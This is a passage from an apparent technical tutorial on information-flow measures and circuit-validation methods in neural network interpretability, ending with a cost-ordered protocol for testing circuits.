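| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever message the node sends, each edge carries a 1 half the time, so neither edge alone contains any information about $M$. But we can work out the message by reading both. If we measured the information on each edge separately, the message would seem to vanish when it leaves the first node and reappear when it reaches the second.

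Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, wanted a definition that rules out this kind of disappearance. According to their definition, edge $i$ carries information about $M$ if there is some set $S$ of other edges at the same time, possibly empty, for which

$$I(M;\, X_i \mid X_S) > 0,$$

where $X_i$ is the signal on edge $i$ and $X_S$ the signals on the edges in $S$. In the example, $I(M; M\oplus K) = 0$ but $I(M; M\oplus K \mid K) = 1$ bit, so the second edge carries information about the message, and by the same reasoning so does the first. Venkatesh and colleagues show that such edges form unbroken paths between suitably defined input and output nodes, and they give an algorithm for finding the paths.

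In this example, pruning would agree with the definition because the message is lost if either edge is missing. They differ for the duplicate signals discussed earlier. With $S$ empty, both copies count as carrying the message under the definition, but pruning can drop one.

The definition can also err in the opposite direction, by counting an edge that carries information about the answer even if no later part of the network uses it, like the correlated input in Mozer and Smolensky's experiment. The measurement also takes a lot of computation, because ruling out flow on one edge means considering every possible set of the other edges. In a transformer, even one of these quantities is hard to estimate, because each signal is a vector of hundreds of numbers.

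*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) tests whether measured flow is related to effects on the output in trained artificial networks. The researchers measured the flow of several variables at once and used the measurements to choose edits meant to prevent unwanted behaviour and preserve wanted behaviour. They studied fairness, where one might look for an edge that carries much information about a person's gender and little about the correct decision. They found that the measurements can suggest where to intervene. If flow predicts the effect of an edit, it measures more than the presence of information. But the researchers call the work an initial exploration and say they haven't tested the approach rigorously enough to make real systems fair with it.

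*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) proposes a method for language models that takes less compute than searching for a mask. It traces contributions through the intact model by calculating how much each attention head contributes to the residual stream at each position, then joins the important contributions into a graph. The method needs neither corrupted prompts nor stand-in values. In the three-unit network, it would show $h_2$ as well as $h_1$.

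But a large contribution isn't necessarily relevant to the task. A head that writes the same vector of length 10 on every prompt contributes more to the stream than a head that writes the right name with a vector of length 1. This may be why, as *The Same But Different* (2024) reports in a study of multilingual language models, the method tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components. The study therefore also used path patching, which replaces the signals on chosen paths with values from another prompt. Except where the paper notes otherwise, both methods gave results consistent with its main claims. This agreement is useful evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. Tracing can include parts irrelevant to the task, and patching can disturb the computation it measures.

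### A protocol in order of cost

Barez and colleagues also recommend checking specificity, the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the task being studied. If deleting a circuit changes the score on its own task by 3 and the scores on two control tasks by 0.5 each, the specificity is $3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75$. A circuit with low specificity may contain parts that almost every task requires, such as the first MLP.

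Together with the other tests, this suggests the following order. The first steps take only a few runs of the model, and a circuit that clearly fails them isn't worth testing further.

1. Remove dead ends from the circuit, and compare what each remaining node responds to in the pruned and the intact model.
2. On new prompts, score the circuit with at least two kinds of stand-in. Then delete it from the intact model and measure the effect on the task and on control tasks.
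3. Compare it with about 100 random circuits that have the same number of edges in each layer. Also switch random subsets of the discarded edges back on. This takes hundreds of runs.
4. Let an adversary choose the subset, with one choice for the whole batch, and attack random circuits equally hard for comparison. Each attack needs gradients and at least 20 steps, and several starting points are better than one.
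5. Repeat the search with new seeds and with a penalty on reusing edges, and run it on a nonsense task or a network with random weights as a control. Each repetition costs as much as the original search.
6. Write down what each part of the circuit is supposed to carry, test this by causal scrubbing, and use it to predict mistakes that the intact model should make. The computation is often cheap, but working out the hypothesis can take a researcher longer than all the other steps.
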